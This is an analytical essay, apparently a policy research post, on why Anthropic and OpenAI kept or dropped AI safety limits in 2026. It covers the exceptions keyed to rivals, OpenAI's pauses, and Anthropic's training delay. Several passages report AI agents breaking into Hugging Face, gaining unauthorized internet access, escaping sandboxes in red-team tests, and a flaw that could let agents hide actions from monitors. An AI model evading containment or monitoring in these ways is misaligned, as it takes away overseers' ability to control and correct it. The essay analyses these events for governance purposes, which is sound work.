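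Williams and Freund became more positive after a closer look. They see three options for a company that can't make a model safe enough while its rivals continue. It could keep its pledge to pause and fall behind, keep the pledge but use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because the second would reward the company for arguing that its model added little risk. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match a rival's better ones if the cost was comparable.

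Williams and Freund's argument is convincing for a pledge that Anthropic would never have kept, but the company could have kept a narrower one, such as a promise to delay any model whose weights it couldn't protect from criminals. They suggest other commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

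They also worry that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. This seems plausible because Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Those companies could follow Anthropic again now that it promises less.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

The pledge to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US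 government.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception, which applies once a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. This trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's because outsiders can see that a rival has released a model but can only guess whether a rival is about to pass a threshold.

The reasoning behind such exceptions is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the exceptions can allow a large loss of protection. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90%. The developer could drop to 91% and still be better protected than the rival, as OpenAI's exception requires, although nine times as many attempts would succeed. This would add little harm if nearly all attackers had already moved to the rival's model,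 but a lot if most were still using the developer's.

Anthropic's 2026 policy made stronger safeguards, rather than weaker ones, the choice that needs a justification. GovAI explains that the company used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Outsiders could have noticed Anthropic using the old exception, because the company would have had to depart from a published standard, but it is much harder to notice that a company hasn't strengthened a safeguard.

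### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Two events led to OpenAI's pauses in August, and the company's account makes it possible to separate some of their effects. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which clearly caused one pause. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

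The written threshold led to other restrictions. After OpenAI found on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, it also began to require monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools. On 18 August, many Astra projects were still on hold because they didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

The cause of OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning is less clear. OpenAI's announcement cites both the incident and the threshold but doesn't give the dates of the pause, so readers can't tell whether the pause began before the finding on Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Both causes probably contributed, but OpenAI has an obvious reason to credit its own policy rather than an embarrassing break-in.

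There is less evidence that the government forced OpenAI to delay Astra. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The framework's requirement to halt development of a Critical model got only a weak test. OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so it never had to keep a confirmed Critical model on hold while working out how to make it safe enough.

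The delay was still costly, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also introduced a useful default. If monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes OpenAI had also tightened its controls in June, when its models approached the top level for biology, but doubts that the framework will hold under commercial pressure.

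OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed.

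OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI's word that it had done enough to restart.

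OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that the company's researchers had raised. No break-in by this model seems to have prompted the decision, which makes it the clearest case of tests stopping a release. But the standard the model failed had no published pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a limit it had set in advance or decided after seeing the results. The recent incidents may also have made OpenAI more cautious.

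### Anthropic's delay and the proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as explaining that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the protection of the weights.

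Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the delay, and he does not attribute it to a published threshold. The delay is therefore evidence that a company can hold back a model without a written promise to do so. It also applies to training, which is the right stage for addressing a risk of theft, rather than to release.

Outside pressure may have contributed. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called on developers to slow down, so he would have faced criticism if his own company had continued at full speed. Anthropic had also gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion.

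Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading can't show what they thought of the delay itself. It is weak evidence that investors don't always punish caution.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule that bars staff from using a new model to research the next one's abilities for 14 days after the new model is trained. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can develop its own successor without human involvement. The two rules differ, but Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei proposes for everyone.

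Altman and Brockman published their proposal for common standards on the same day. One reason they gave for the proposal was the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

### Why companies keep some limits and drop others

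One argument for setting a limit in advance is that it makes motivated reasoning harder. People who want to launch a model can usually find a reason to think it is safe, but they can't easily change a definition they published a year earlier. Astra supports this argument, because OpenAI had defined Critical cyber ability 16 months before it had a model that might qualify. If it had written the definition in August 2026, it could have set the level just above Astra's ability.

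But OpenAI hadn't specified in advance which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and it decided this within weeks, while it was preparing to launch. Its published limit therefore constrained how it judged Astra's danger much more than how it judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. A developer that wants a limit to be hard to evade should define beforehand both how it will classify a model's danger and which safeguards are sufficient.

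Limits set in advance also fail if the company can rewrite them when they are about to apply. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insider threats just before it applied ASL-3, and removed a research threshold when it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. Each change may have been reasonable, but a company that revises a rule at such a moment can't show outsiders, or perhaps itself, that convenience wasn't part of the reason.

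The competing explanation is that companies abandon limits their rivals don't share. Anthropic gave this reason for its rewrite in February, and OpenAI's call for common standards suggests the same concern. But competition evidently doesn't prevent every pause, since OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for a rival to do the same.

The difference may lie in how long the company expects to wait. Suppose it cares only about money. It will keep a limit as long as the delay costs less than the lost customers, staff and trust that would follow from breaking it:

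**Longest acceptable delay = cost of breaking the limit ÷ cost of a week's delay**

An example with invented figures shows how both explanations can be true. If breaking the limit would cost the company $3 billion and each week's delay costs $500 million, it will wait up to six weeks. A single $1 million penalty under California's law would add about 20 minutes to that wait. If a rival is about to launch a similar model and each week's delay now costs $1.5 billion, the company will wait up to two weeks. Publishing a limit raises the cost of breaking it because more people notice, while a close rival raises the cost of waiting.

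This fits the cases fairly well. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, and its September pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic planned a delay of at least six weeks. In each case the company could expect to finish its repairs fairly soon. The pledge that Anthropic dropped could have required it to wait for defences against the most capable states, and RAND considered such defences unachievable at the time. Amodei makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but supports slowing it down.

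Competition can also push companies towards stricter limits. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also says that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety only some of the time, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. His larger objection is that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so a company could keep all its promises and still accept too much risk.

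These cases come from two companies, which chose what to disclose and had reasons to present their motives favourably. If a company quietly decided that a model was just below a threshold, outsiders might never learn that it had faced a choice. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done in August without its framework, although its September pause suggests that an incident alone can prompt a pause.

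The limits would face a harder test if a model had clearly crossed a published threshold, a close rival was already selling something similar, and nobody knew when the safeguards would be ready. Neither company's pauses in 2026 met all three conditions. Both companies now want rules that would also apply to their rivals, and Amodei would let regulators block training or release when safeguards haven't kept up with a model's abilities. Such a rule would reduce the commercial cost of waiting, because a rival covered by it couldn't launch an equally dangerous model in the meantime.
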